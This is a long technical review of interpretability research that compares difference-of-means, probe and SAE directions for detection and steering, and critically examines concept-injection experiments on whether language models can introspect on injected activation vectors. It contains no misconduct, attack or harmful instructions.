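The paper reports gains of 4 to 16 points. Difference of means gained about 7 points on average in Llama and 1 point in Gemma, where each answer counts for 2 points. Probe directions gained more in Llama, about 9 points on average, but started from a lower score.

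Zhao and colleagues also tuned the filtered vectors more. For Llama, they tried seven feature counts and five values of m, in addition to tuning the steering strength, and the paper lists no separate questions for choosing among these settings. The political result is probably too large for the extra tuning alone to explain, but most of the other results could be due to it. When they enlarged the features outside the selection instead, steering generally got worse. This shows that the selected features matter for steering, but they could still include a confound that steers well.

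### Which direction to use

The three kinds of direction differ in what they need and in what they are likely to contain:

| | Difference of means | Probe | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Examples with and without the concept | The same | None for training the SAE, but some for finding and checking a feature |
| Confounds | Keeps each one in proportion to its gap | Shrinks loose ones and enlarges consistent ones | Has no contrast set, but choosing a feature with confounded examples can pick the confound |
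| Coverage | Everything that differs on average, often several features | Whatever separates the examples | Often part of the concept, sometimes none of it |
| Interpretation | Has no label, so someone has to take it apart | Hardest, because some weights only cancel noise | Has a label, which may not match its effect |

For detection with labelled examples, the difference of means is a good default. It matched the probe on AxBench's balanced texts, beat it when positives were rare, and needs no training. A probe is worth the extra effort when its training texts resemble the texts it will monitor and the experimenter has made sure that no unrelated cue consistently accompanies the concept. SAE features chosen by their labels alone are the weakest of the three detectors, though choosing them with labelled examples closes most of the gap.

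For steering, prompting is the best choice when it is available. Among methods that change the model internally, trained directions such as ReFT-r1 did best, and making the 144 training examples for each concept costs less than a cent. Of the three simpler kinds of direction, the difference of means is the safest choice for a concept fixed in advance, and the probe direction is the worst. An SAE feature can match or beat the difference of means, but only after someone has tested what steering with it does.

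SAE features are a better choice when nobody knows what to look for, or when labelled examples would all share the same confound. But they require an SAE for the right model and layer, and some behaviours may have no suitable feature. When Xie instructed a model to include a particular word in its answer, almost the same features were active as without the instruction.

None of these scores measures whether a vector changes only the intended concept. AxBench's judge gives full marks to a fluent answer that includes the concept and follows the instruction, even if the vector has also changed the tone, format or subject. ReFT-r1 may be more likely to cause such side effects than the difference of means, because its training rewards anything that makes GPT-4o mini's answers more probable, including matching their style. Its lead in steering is therefore not evidence that it comes closer to how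 Gemma represents the concept.

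## The word vectors injected in introspection experiments

In a concept injection experiment, researchers can check the model's report against the concept they injected, such as bread. But they only know which numbers they added, and whether those numbers represent bread in the model depends on how they made the vector.

### Lindsey's experiment

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the method on Anthropic's Claude models. In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. He then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Lindsey starts adding the vector at the line break before this question and continues until the end of the reply.

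Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges the replies. A reply succeeds only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought (detection) and names the right concept (identification). The report has to come before the concept's name. Otherwise the tested model could write about bread for a while and then infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, then Anthropic's most capable model, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. With nothing injected, it never reported an injected thought in 100 trials. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, so 20% is about 10 successes, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Choosing the best combination afterwards probably raised the figure a little, but not all the way from zero.

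The failures show that a vector can affect a reply without the model reporting it. In one trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied any injected thought and continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths the concept could dominate the reply, as when injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

### A pair of prompts, or one word against many

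Lindsey made his first vectors from pairs of prompts. For "all caps", he subtracted the activation on a control prompt from the activation on a prompt in capital letters. When he injected this vector, Opus 4.1 reported a thought about loudness or shouting.

Lindsey writes that this kind of subtraction "isolates a vector representing the conceptual difference between the two scenarios". But with only one pair, incidental differences between the two prompts don't average out. Text in capitals, for example, tends to split into more and rarer tokens, and people associate it with anger. The model's answer would fit either a vector for capital letters or a vector for shouting. Lindsey also calls these examples cherry-picked, because he chose the prompts and injection strengths by hand.

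For the main results he used a more uniform recipe. He recorded the activation on the last token before the reply to "Tell me about {word}." for each of 50 words, and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

v(bread) = h(bread) − mean of h(w) over the 100 baseline words w

Each word vector is a difference of means with a single positive example. The contrast set is the baseline words, which include desks, honey, glaciers and justice.

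Lindsey supports the claim that these vectors represent their words by showing that strong enough steering with them makes the words appear in the model's replies. A vector could have this effect and still contain a good deal else. He lists this as a limitation, writing that the vectors "may carry other meanings for the model besides the one we intend", and suggests repeating the experiments with vectors made in other ways.

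### Meaning and readiness to speak

The vector for a word probably also encodes preparation to talk about that word. The activation at the last token before the reply should reflect the coming answer as well as the concept of bread, because the model has to start answering there. Subtraction removes the preparation common to all the words, but leaves any that is specific to talking about bread.

In another experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended. He explains that this effect is plausible because the vectors come from a point where the model is "about to talk about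 that concept".

A different experiment suggests that the vectors also contain something less tied to what the model says. Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence. As they wrote it, their activations were more similar to the "aquariums" vector than to the vectors for other words. In Opus 4.1 this similarity disappeared by the last layer, so it would have had almost no effect on the output. The evidence is limited because the instruction contained the word "aquariums". Lindsey also thinks models probably do this with much the same mechanism they use to talk about a topic on request.

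Readiness to talk about bread could also produce false reports of introspection, because only a "yes, I detect a thought" gives the model an opening to mention bread. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention bread either way, but its detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials. Readiness to talk about bread therefore doesn't seem to cause the "yes", though it may well help the model find the right word afterwards.

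*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) compares two kinds of vector for mathematical concepts in R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. Concept vectors tracked what a text was about, but only the "writing vectors" made the model write the concept's name. The writing vectors carried little information about the text beyond whether the word was about to appear. They distinguished the point 64 tokens before a concept's first mention from earlier parts of the same text with an AUC of only 0.59.

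Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, build word vectors by averaging the activations over the word's own tokens in "Here is a word: bread" and subtracting the same average for 99 baseline words. These vectors should contain less readiness, because the model has no request to answer yet at those tokens. However, the paper's task doesn't show whether a model can name such a concept, because the model only has to identify which of nine sentences the researchers altered. Another option would be to have the model read about bread and reply only "OK". The coming reply would then be the same for every word, so it would cancel in the subtraction.

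### Random and negated vectors

Lindsey found that, at strength 4, negated word vectors were about as effective as the originals at making Opus 4.1 report an injected thought. The negated bread vector, for example, is the average of the other words minus bread. It has no obvious meaning and should push the model away from the topic of bread. The result suggests that these reports don't depend on the model's readiness to say the word, because reversing the vector should then have prevented them.

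Random vectors worked less well. They had no effect until their length matched that of a word vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main experiment, and even then the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials. With both random and negated vectors, the concepts the model named had no visible pattern, and included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Detection therefore doesn't require a vector with a recognisable meaning, which is one reason to suspect that the model is responding to abnormal activations in general.

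Word vectors can still make a model report an injected thought when random vectors don't. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) used Lindsey's recipe in Gemma-3-27B, a Google model that accepts images, while showing it a plain grey picture. The model reported an injected thought on 44.7% of 150 trials with word vectors and on none of 150 with random vectors. Length can't explain this difference, because they scaled every vector to 20% of the length of the activation it was added to.

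The scaling also matters when comparing layers. In this model, unscaled word vectors become about twenty times longer between layers 21 and 41, so the same multiple of a vector can be a much larger intervention in a later layer. Even with scaling, injection worked best at layer 37 of 62, so vector length alone doesn't explain the advantage of layers somewhat past the middle.

### What happens if the other words change

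Would a different set of baseline words give the same results? Some of the answer follows from the formula. Let m be the average activation for one baseline set and m′ the average for another. Changing the set changes the vector for any word c by

(h(c) − m′) − (h(c) − m) = m − m′

The word c has dropped out, so every word vector shifts by the same amount, the difference between the two baseline averages.

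Suppose activations have two axes, one for food and one for how concrete a thing is. The average physical object is at (0, 2) and the average abstraction is at (0, −2).

| Word | Activation | Vector with objects as the baseline | Vector with abstractions as the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Justice | (0, −2) | (0, −4) | (0, 0) |

Both vectors shift by (0, 4). The bread vector goes from entirely about food to mostly about concreteness, and the justice vector becomes zero. But the difference between the two vectors is (3, 4) with either baseline.

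The shift would be the same whichever word was injected, so it can't explain why a model says "bread" after one injection and "dust" after another. It could explain why the model reports anything at all, since the model might respond to the shift itself. It could also make the word harder to identify, because the word-specific part would be a smaller share of the vector.

The size of the shift depends on how the sets differ. If both are random draws from the same pool, the shift should be about 20% as long as a typical word vector with 50 words in each set, about 14% with 100, and smaller still with larger sets. Redrawing the list should therefore matter little. Consistent with this, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average detection rate of 38.2% with 100 baseline words, similar to the rate Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found with 50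 in the same Gemma model and layer. The two experiments also differed in their prompts, injection strengths and injected words, so this is only a rough check.

Larger samples don't help if the sets come from different pools. Lindsey's baseline words mostly name things one can touch or visit, with about fifteen abstract nouns. The vector for an abstract word should therefore include "abstract rather than physical", which might also make it longer. This could partly explain why Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, such as "betrayal" and "tradition". It can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma shows nearly the opposite pattern. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, it detected vivid, concrete words such as "garlic" most often and never detected some others, including "irony" and "karma".

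Other groups have changed the contrast more drastically:

- Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, contrast "Please talk about bread." with "Please talk about anything." Every vector made this way could include having a definite topic, which Lindsey's baseline cancels. They take a principal component instead of a mean difference, so the shift between the two recipes isn't exactly constant.
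- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, subtract activations on neutral prompts from activations on prompts related to each of 821 concepts, which may also leave a common piece.
- Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, extend Lindsey's recipe to 500 nouns, but also build vectors from 20 positive and 20 negative sentences per concept. In one case the two sets contrast deterministic with probabilistic algorithms. Each concept then has its own contrast set, and a confound can affect one vector without affecting the others.

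### What 500 word vectors have in common

Macar and colleagues made vectors at layer 37 of Gemma for Lindsey's 50 words and 450 more. Each vector has 5,376 numbers. The cosine similarity between pairs of vectors averaged 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281.

The low average means the vectors have little in common as a group. If they all shared a large component, most of the cosines would be positive. An average of 0.032 corresponds to a shared component about 18% as long as a typical vector, so this baseline was close to the centre of the 500 words.

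The standard deviation of the cosines, 0.281, is more surprising. It is about twenty times the 0.014 expected for random directions in 5,376 dimensions, and matches what random directions would have in a space of about 13 dimensions. The word vectors must therefore differ from one another largely along a small number of common axes. Injecting "bread" moves the activation along axes that many other words also use, in the same or the opposite direction, rather than along one unique to bread.

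Some of this overlap comes from the words' meanings, since bread and garlic are both foods. The overlap becomes a confound if an axis makes the model report a thought for reasons unrelated to the particular word.

#### Facts against confusion

One axis, the first principal component, accounts for 18.4% of the variance among the vectors (after scaling them to equal length). With random vectors, it would account for well under 1%.

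This axis is closely related to detection. Macar and colleagues injected each word 100 times. The model never reported a thought for 63 words, and reported one at least 90% of the time for 55. They divided the words at a detection rate of 32%, which they chose because it made the two groups easiest to tell apart from their vectors. They then subtracted the average vector of the less detected words from that of the more detected ones. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the first principal component. Some agreement is expected, because large features tend to dominate a difference of means.

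Applying the model's output layer to this direction showed that one end favoured tokens such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other "confused" and "ambiguous". Prompts about code, science and concrete objects lay towards the "facts" end, while prompts about abstract concepts and the model's own identity lay towards the "confused" end. Steering towards "facts" made replies more assertive and enthusiastic, and less cautious.

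This axis may come partly from the prompts used to make the vectors, since "Tell me about garlic" calls for a list of facts and "Tell me about karma" calls for a more hedged discussion. If so, the axis reflects the kind of reply the model is about to give, and would be another form of readiness to speak. Taking the vectors from the word's own tokens, as Rubin and colleagues do, would test this.

The direction between the two groups doesn't depend on the baseline, because changing the baseline shifts both group averages equally. But the baseline does determine where each word lies along that direction. A baseline of abstract words would probably move every vector towards "facts". Macar and colleagues also injected artificial vectors at various points on the line through the two group averages. Detection rose steeply along the line and passed 50% slightly beyond the average for the more detected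 words. A suitable baseline might therefore raise detection for every word without adding any information about the words to their vectors.

#### How easily a word is spoken

Macar and colleagues also measured how strongly each vector favours its own word when fed directly to the output layer. They could do this for the 419 words that are a single token. The strength had a rank correlation of 0.605 with position along the "facts" direction, so vectors nearer the "facts" end generally favour their own words more strongly.

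The measure of ease of speaking predicted detection much less well than the position did, with a correlation of 0.367 rather than 0.607. Turning the vectors of undetected words towards the output directions for nearby tokens also did not raise their detection rates. Ease of speaking therefore seems to accompany detection more than cause it. The measure is crude, though, because it skips the 24 layers between the injection and the output.

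#### Swapping parts of the vectors

If position along the "facts" direction decided everything, exchanging it between detected and undetected words should exchange their detection rates. Macar and colleagues split each vector into its component along this direction and the remainder, and combined parts from different words. They started either from a detected word and replaced one part, or from an undetected word and replaced the other, so each kind of combination appears twice in their results:

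| Component along "facts" from | Remainder from | Detection, starting from a detected word | Detection, starting from an undetected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected word | Detected word | 66.1% | |
| Undetected word | Detected word | 39.0% | 32.8% |
| Detected word | Undetected word | 44.4% | 34.2% |
| Undetected word | Undetected word | | 8.8% |

Each replacement moved the detection rate a little less than halfway towards the other group's rate, so the "facts" component and the remainder both matter a great deal, and by about the same amount. In the middle rows, the last two columns should agree, because both contain the same kind of mixture with randomly chosen partners. They differ by 6 and 10 points, so the experiment can't show which part matters more.

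#### Steering both ways

In one test, Macar and colleagues took pairs of words, A and B, and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions, A − B and B − A. If the model reported a thought whenever an activation moved far enough along one particular direction, at most one of the two injections could trigger a report. Both did so 23.3% of the time for pairs of well-detected words and 3.2% of the time for pairs of poorly detected words.

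This rules out a single direction with a threshold. Subtracting the vector for word B from the vector for word A cancels the baseline average, leaving the activation for A minus the activation for B. So the model can report a thought even when Lindsey's baseline words don't contribute to the vector, although this test doesn't show whether it would name the right word.

Removing the "facts" direction from the vectors of well-detected words left other common axes, including casual versus formal, concrete versus abstract, and emotions versus careers. Injecting any of these three in either direction could make the model report a thought. This would help explain why negated vectors worked for Lindsey, since reversing a vector leaves it on the same axes.

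#### Features behind a single word

Macar and colleagues also traced the effect of the "bread" vector through SAE features. They ran the SAE on full activations at increasing injection strengths, which avoids the missing-constant problem that Mayne and colleagues found when decomposing vectors directly. At the injection layer, the features that contributed to detection included some related to food and some not specific to any concept.

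The later layers also had a mixture of specific and general features. A feature for astronomy responded mainly to "constellations", but one for interjections and informal transitions responded to "bread", "trees", "monuments" and "constellations". Another, for words that introduce a direct answer, responded to "orchids", "trees", "monuments" and "granite". Features in later layers may reflect how the model reacts to an injection more than what the vector contains, so the general features at the injection layer are better evidence that the bread vector is composite and that part of what makes the model report a thought is unrelated to bread.

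## What a model's report of an injected concept can show

If a researcher injects a bread vector and the model replies that it detects a thought about bread, the reply is accurate, but that doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Steering with a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely in almost any reply, so a model that has to name something may say "bread" without having detected an injection. In 2025, Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett called this problem causal bypassing. The injection causes an accurate report, but not through the internal state that the report describes.

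A report can also bypass its subject by relying on something correlated with it. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, using reports about a single neuron, a small unit within a layer. A neuron has a definite value at each token that needs no interpretation. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B to report that value, and on ordinary text the reports followed the true values closely. Then they overwrote the neuron's value while the model ran. For neurons in late layers, at any token before the last, the reports were almost unrelated to the new value. Reports on early layers were more accurate, with correlations of up to 0.86 in layer 2. The models had probably learned to predict the late neurons' values from the text, as a person could guess that a neuron for legal language is active in a contract.

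Tang and colleagues therefore require a model to pass both tests. A model that does well on ordinary text but fails on overwritten values is bypassing the neuron. A model with the opposite results can detect an anomaly but doesn't read the natural signal. To get models to do well on both, they trained them on a weighted sum of the two errors:

error = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on overwritten values)

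plus a penalty for changes to the model's ordinary predictions. The skill carried over to new token positions, but not to neurons or layers absent from the training.

Concept injection covers only the half of this test in which activations are overwritten. The half that uses natural activations would require measuring how strongly an ordinary activation represents the concept of bread, which needs a direction that represents bread and little else.

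### A push towards "yes"

An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected concept vectors while the model read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected a thought there. Without an injection, the score (logit) for "yes" was 3.96 lower than for "no". When they judged detection by the shift from this baseline, accuracy reached 97.3% for the strongest injections at the first layer.

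The same injections also raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" on factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At the setting with 97.3% accuracy, the score rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. On the detection question, "no" would still be ahead by 0.77 on average after the rise of 3.19, so the 97.3% describes which way the scores moved, not what the model would have answered.

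*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports the same correlation. In its main text, it also attributes the correlation to a push towards "yes", but in an appendix it interprets the correlation as evidence of real sensitivity to the injection. The first explanation is more convincing, because real detection should affect the detection question much more than a question about breathing underwater.

Larger models have passed similar controls. Lindsey found that injections did not make Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 answer "yes" to factual questions more often. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues put 100 factual questions to Gemma-3-27B during injections, and none of its correct "no" answers changed to "yes".

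These controls count answers, though, and an injection can raise the score for "yes" without changing the answer. Suppose an injection adds 3.2 to that score on every question. If "no" leads by 4, as it roughly did on Llama's detection question, the probability of "yes" rises from 2% to 31%. If "no" leads by 10, as it might on an easy factual question, the probability rises from 0.005% to 0.1%, and the answer practically never changes.

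*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* has the better control, because Lederman and Mahowald also looked at the scores for "yes" and "no" inside two models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On factual questions, injections mostly lowered "yes" relative to "no". On the detection question, they raised the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even on trials where the model answered "no". A push towards "yes" on every question can't produce both results.

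A narrower bias could still affect only questions framed like the detection question. Lederman and Mahowald kept the framing, in which the researcher does something on half of the trials, but changed what the researcher claimed to do. With concepts injected at layer 30 at the highest strength, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent replies. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it answered "yes" in 16.3% of coherent replies, but always "no" without an injection. Detection at that layer averaged 53.9% over all strengths, so the bias could account for a sizeable part of it, but not all.

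Lederman and Mahowald also showed the steered model a transcript of the experiment and asked whether the other model in the transcript had received an injection. The steered model had no evidence about the other model, yet at many layers it answered "yes" about as often as it did about itself. In some early layers it answered "yes" much less often about the other model, and they at first took this as evidence that models have direct access to their own states.

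They lost confidence in that reading after a further test. When the transcript was about the model itself, reports in the early layers were just as low, so the length of the prompt seems to have caused the gap. With a short prompt, reports about another model rose sharply but often stayed below the model's reports about itself. The model may therefore have some real advantage in reporting on itself, but the size of that advantage depends heavily on the wording.

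### Three thousand apples

Detecting an injection and identifying the injected concept may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts at many layers and strengths. At the best layers, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and named 13.9% correctly, and Llama detected 31.7% and named 12.9%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%.

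They conclude that the models notice that something has happened and then guess what it was. On this account, correct names appear only because steering makes the model more likely to talk about the concept. Several results from Qwen support this:

- When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, detection barely changed. Mentions of the concept became much rarer for injections at layer 50 or later.
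- Wrong names came about 12 words into a reply. Correct names took longer, about 43 words for injections at layer 35, as if steering needed time to overcome the default guess.
- When the researchers put the concept's name into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, naming improved by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.

They also argue that the wrong names are unrelated to the injected concepts. This is partly a result of the grading, because the judge had to accept any name in the same area of meaning, such as "cold" for "snow", and count only clearly unrelated names as wrong. The frequency of "apple" among the wrong names is still striking. But a few near misses would have been better evidence that the models have some access to the content, and the grading counted near misses as correct.

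The vectors themselves may be part of the reason the models answered "apple". Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether it had a special interest in fruits while injecting ten concepts such as "editor", "winner" and "statement". It normally answered "no", but with the injections it answered "yes" 22.7% of the time. All the vectors may share a component because they were computed by contrast with neutral prompts. If that component pushes Qwen towards fruit, "apple" would be a roughly correct description of it. Subtracting the average of all 821 vectors from each one would test this. "Apple" may also be Qwen's default word, since Qwen gives it a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Llama gives it only 0.01%, so a default word can't explain why Llama answered "apple" too.

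Gemma-3-27B seems to do more than guess. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected concepts into the model and asked it either about an injected thought or for the first word that came to mind. It named the concept on 31.3% of trials when asked about an injected thought and on 3.3% when asked for the first word. The injection was the same in both cases, so steering towards the word can't easily explain the difference. None of the other five models they tested showed this advantage. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of the injections but named the concept on only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% when asked for the first word.

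*Latent Introspection* goes further to rule out the possibility that the injected vector simply makes the model more likely to say a particular word. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first turn of a conversation, then removed the vector. They then gave the model a numbered list of the concepts in random order and asked which one they had injected. The answer was a digit, so a tendency to say "truth" or "music" could not produce it.

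The measure of success was mutual information in bits, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. With nine equally likely concepts, the maximum is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The model reached 0.61 bits with no background information, which is like narrowing nine concepts down to about six. After reading a document about how a model could access its earlier states, it reached 1.05 bits, which is like narrowing them down to about four. With a different prompt, it reached 1.66 bits, and identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

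These figures come from late layers, because the signal weakens just before the output. Consistent mistakes also count as information, so a model that always answered "love" when the concept was "cats" would still score well.

Lederman and Mahowald object that the effects of steering can persist without the model recognising them. Traces of "truth" in the stored activations from the first turn could make that word stand out in the list, just as a text about truth would. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They found that the model identified the concept best with a prompt for which it detected the injection no better than chance. The experiment therefore shows that information about the concept survives and can affect a choice, but not that the model recognises where that information came from.

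### Mistaking a suggestive prompt for an injection

On Lindsey's injection trials, the activations had been altered and were also unusual, so a model that responds to anything unusual would give the same answers as one that detects interventions. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two possibilities by adding trials in which they changed only the prompt. They began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and had to bring it up in every reply.

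In some tests, the model could answer only "injection" or "nothing". In others, it could also answer that the researchers had manipulated the prompt. The table gives the percentage of each answer in three of the tests. Where a row adds up to less than 100, most of the remaining replies were invalid.

| Model | What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Nothing | 100.0 | 0.0 | not offered |
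| Gemma-3-27B | Injected a concept | 86.9 | 10.9 | not offered |
| Gemma-3-27B | Changed the prompt | 51.5 | 48.5 | not offered |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Injected a concept | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Changed the prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing | 50.8 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Injected a concept | 36.5 | 28.9 | 30.0 |
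| Llama 3.1 8B | Changed the prompt | 31.2 | 30.9 | 37.1 |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after a suggestive prompt as after a real injection. This was a slightly unfair test, because no available answer better described a prompt meant to make Gemma obsessed with sushi. When a third option was available, the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered almost at random.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports track something generally unusual rather than interventions on activations. The larger Llama's results don't fit this perfectly. When it reported some kind of manipulation, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after a suggestive prompt, so it could probably tell the two apart, though poorly. The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. In the main experiments, the best setting for this Llama was layer 2 of 80.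 An injection that early changes a word before the model has done much processing, so it may have much the same effect as different text. Injections two thirds of the way through the model, like Lindsey's, might be easier to tell from a prompt.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found the same confusion between sources in images. With one wording of the prompt, Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures of objects when nothing had been injected. The reported thoughts were associations, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. Gemma also made the opposite error. At double the usual injection strength, it reported seeing the injected concept in a blank grey picture on 51% of trials. In *Latent Introspection*, the model did about as well when the prompt falsely stated that the researchers had retrained its weights, so it apparently couldn't tell what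 kind of intervention had occurred.

The "anything unusual" explanation still needs some limits, because random vectors of the same length never led Gemma to report a thought in the picture experiment.

Researchers also disagree about whether noticing an anomaly counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues reserve the word for a process that represents the model's own states as states. In their example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation becomes too long could be highly reliable without representing anything about the model. By this standard, even a model that passed their three-option test would not have shown introspection. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, count the detection of an internal change as introspective if the report depends on that change and isn't a direct translation of it into an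 answer. The experiments are better suited to the second definition because they can test whether a report depends on a change, but can't easily test whether one state represents another.

### Finding the altered sentence

A bias towards answering "yes" can't help a model identify where an injection was made. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them and asked which. When the injection was at layer 2, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after roughly the first third of the layers.

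Training helps even a very small model. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on this task rose from 9.6% to 60.6% after training on examples with concept vectors, but only to 14.9% after training on random vectors. Accuracy at comparing strengths also rose, from 30.2% to 52.2%. The paper reports this as transfer of the skill, but guessing gives 50%, so the training mostly removed a tendency to choose the wrong sentence.

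The main doubt about these results is that the location may be too easy to read. Rubin and colleagues ran a version with nine sentences on OLMo 3 32B, which has public checkpoints from many points in training. They injected vectors four times as long as a typical activation at the first layer. They trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activation at the prompt's last token, and compared the probe's answers with the model's. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

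| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe was already right 37.2% of the time on an untrained network with random weights. In a separate experiment with other untrained networks, the researchers removed the question and the instructions. A probe reading a token 256 places after the list still found the altered sentence 21.5% of the time. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones even when its weights are random, so a large enough change leaves a trace that depends on where the change was made. The trace disappeared when the researchers blocked attention to the altered sentence.

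This makes success at the task less impressive, since a model only has to learn to use a signal that its architecture already provides. But the comparison favours the probe, which had 288 labelled examples for each fit, while the model had none. The comparison also doesn't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe. The injections were very strong, though earlier ones were too. Rubin and colleagues estimate that the vector used for the 88% result was about twice as long as a typical activation.

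Zou and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce its answer. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens and also allowed the answer "none". Gemma-3-12B named the right position on 66% of trials with an injection and answered "none" on 88% of trials without one. Qwen3-4B scored 54% and 89%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 44% and 63%. These figures are for concepts the researchers had selected because the models located them well.

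In each model, one or two attention heads in a later layer had the largest effect on which position the model named. During an injection, these "router" heads attended more to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected this attention to another candidate position, the models most often named that position instead. A separate group of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers affected whether the models named a position. Replacing their outputs with those from a run without an injection made the models answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the location.

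The router heads seem to work much like the heads that models use to look up a word earlier in a text, so pointing to the right token may require no special ability to monitor internal states. The gate heads are harder to explain this way because they distinguish whether anything happened.

### A circuit for detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a similar division of labour in Gemma-3-27B, found with a different method. Macar and colleagues replaced parts of the model with learned features, much like those of an SAE, and traced how an injection leads to a "yes". The circuit has two stages:

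1. Soon after the injection, "evidence carrier" features respond to the disturbance. Different vectors activate different carriers, and the response grows with the injection strength.
2. The carriers suppress a common set of "gate" features in later layers. These normally make the model answer "no", so the model becomes more likely to report a thought.

Mostly separate parts of the model, in still later layers, name the concept.

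This is the best evidence that detection involves more than a direct effect of the vector on the answer. It also fits the claim that detection doesn't depend on the concept, because many different disturbances lead to the same gates. But a general anomaly detector would also turn many kinds of disturbance into a single signal, so the circuit doesn't settle the question that suggestive prompts raised. It would help to know whether those prompts suppress the same gates.

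The circuit is absent in the version of Gemma without chat training, which reported a thought on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. In an OLMo model, the ability to tell these trials apart appeared at the stage of training that taught the model to prefer one of two answers. But OLMo's base model already scored 89.6% on the sentence task, so locating a disturbance and deciding whether to report one seem to be different skills.

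Because the gates produce "no" by default, a denial is weak evidence that the model has detected nothing. Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, and at moderate strength its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen without changing the model. When the prompt included the document about access to earlier states, the probability of "yes" after an injection was close to 100% when read out around layer 60 of 64, but 39.9% in the final output.

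### How much each claim depends on the vector

To show that a model detected an injection, researchers need only compare trials with an injection to trials without one. Even if a "bread" vector is mostly a mixture of formality and readiness to talk, the researchers still altered the activations, so a "yes" is correct. The claim fails if these other components themselves push the model towards "yes", so the detection controls have to use the same vectors as the experiment. Comparisons between concepts are less secure. If a model detects "garlic" more often than "karma", the cause may be the model's grasp of garlic or something else in the garlic vector, such as its position on the axis from "confused" to "facts".

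A model's report of which sentence was altered depends even less on the vector. With injections at layer 6, OLMo found the altered sentence on 42.8% of trials with concept vectors and on 32.6% with random vectors, which have no meaning. With random vectors, the models in Zou and colleagues' experiment did worse than guessing, but they could answer "none", which counted as an error.

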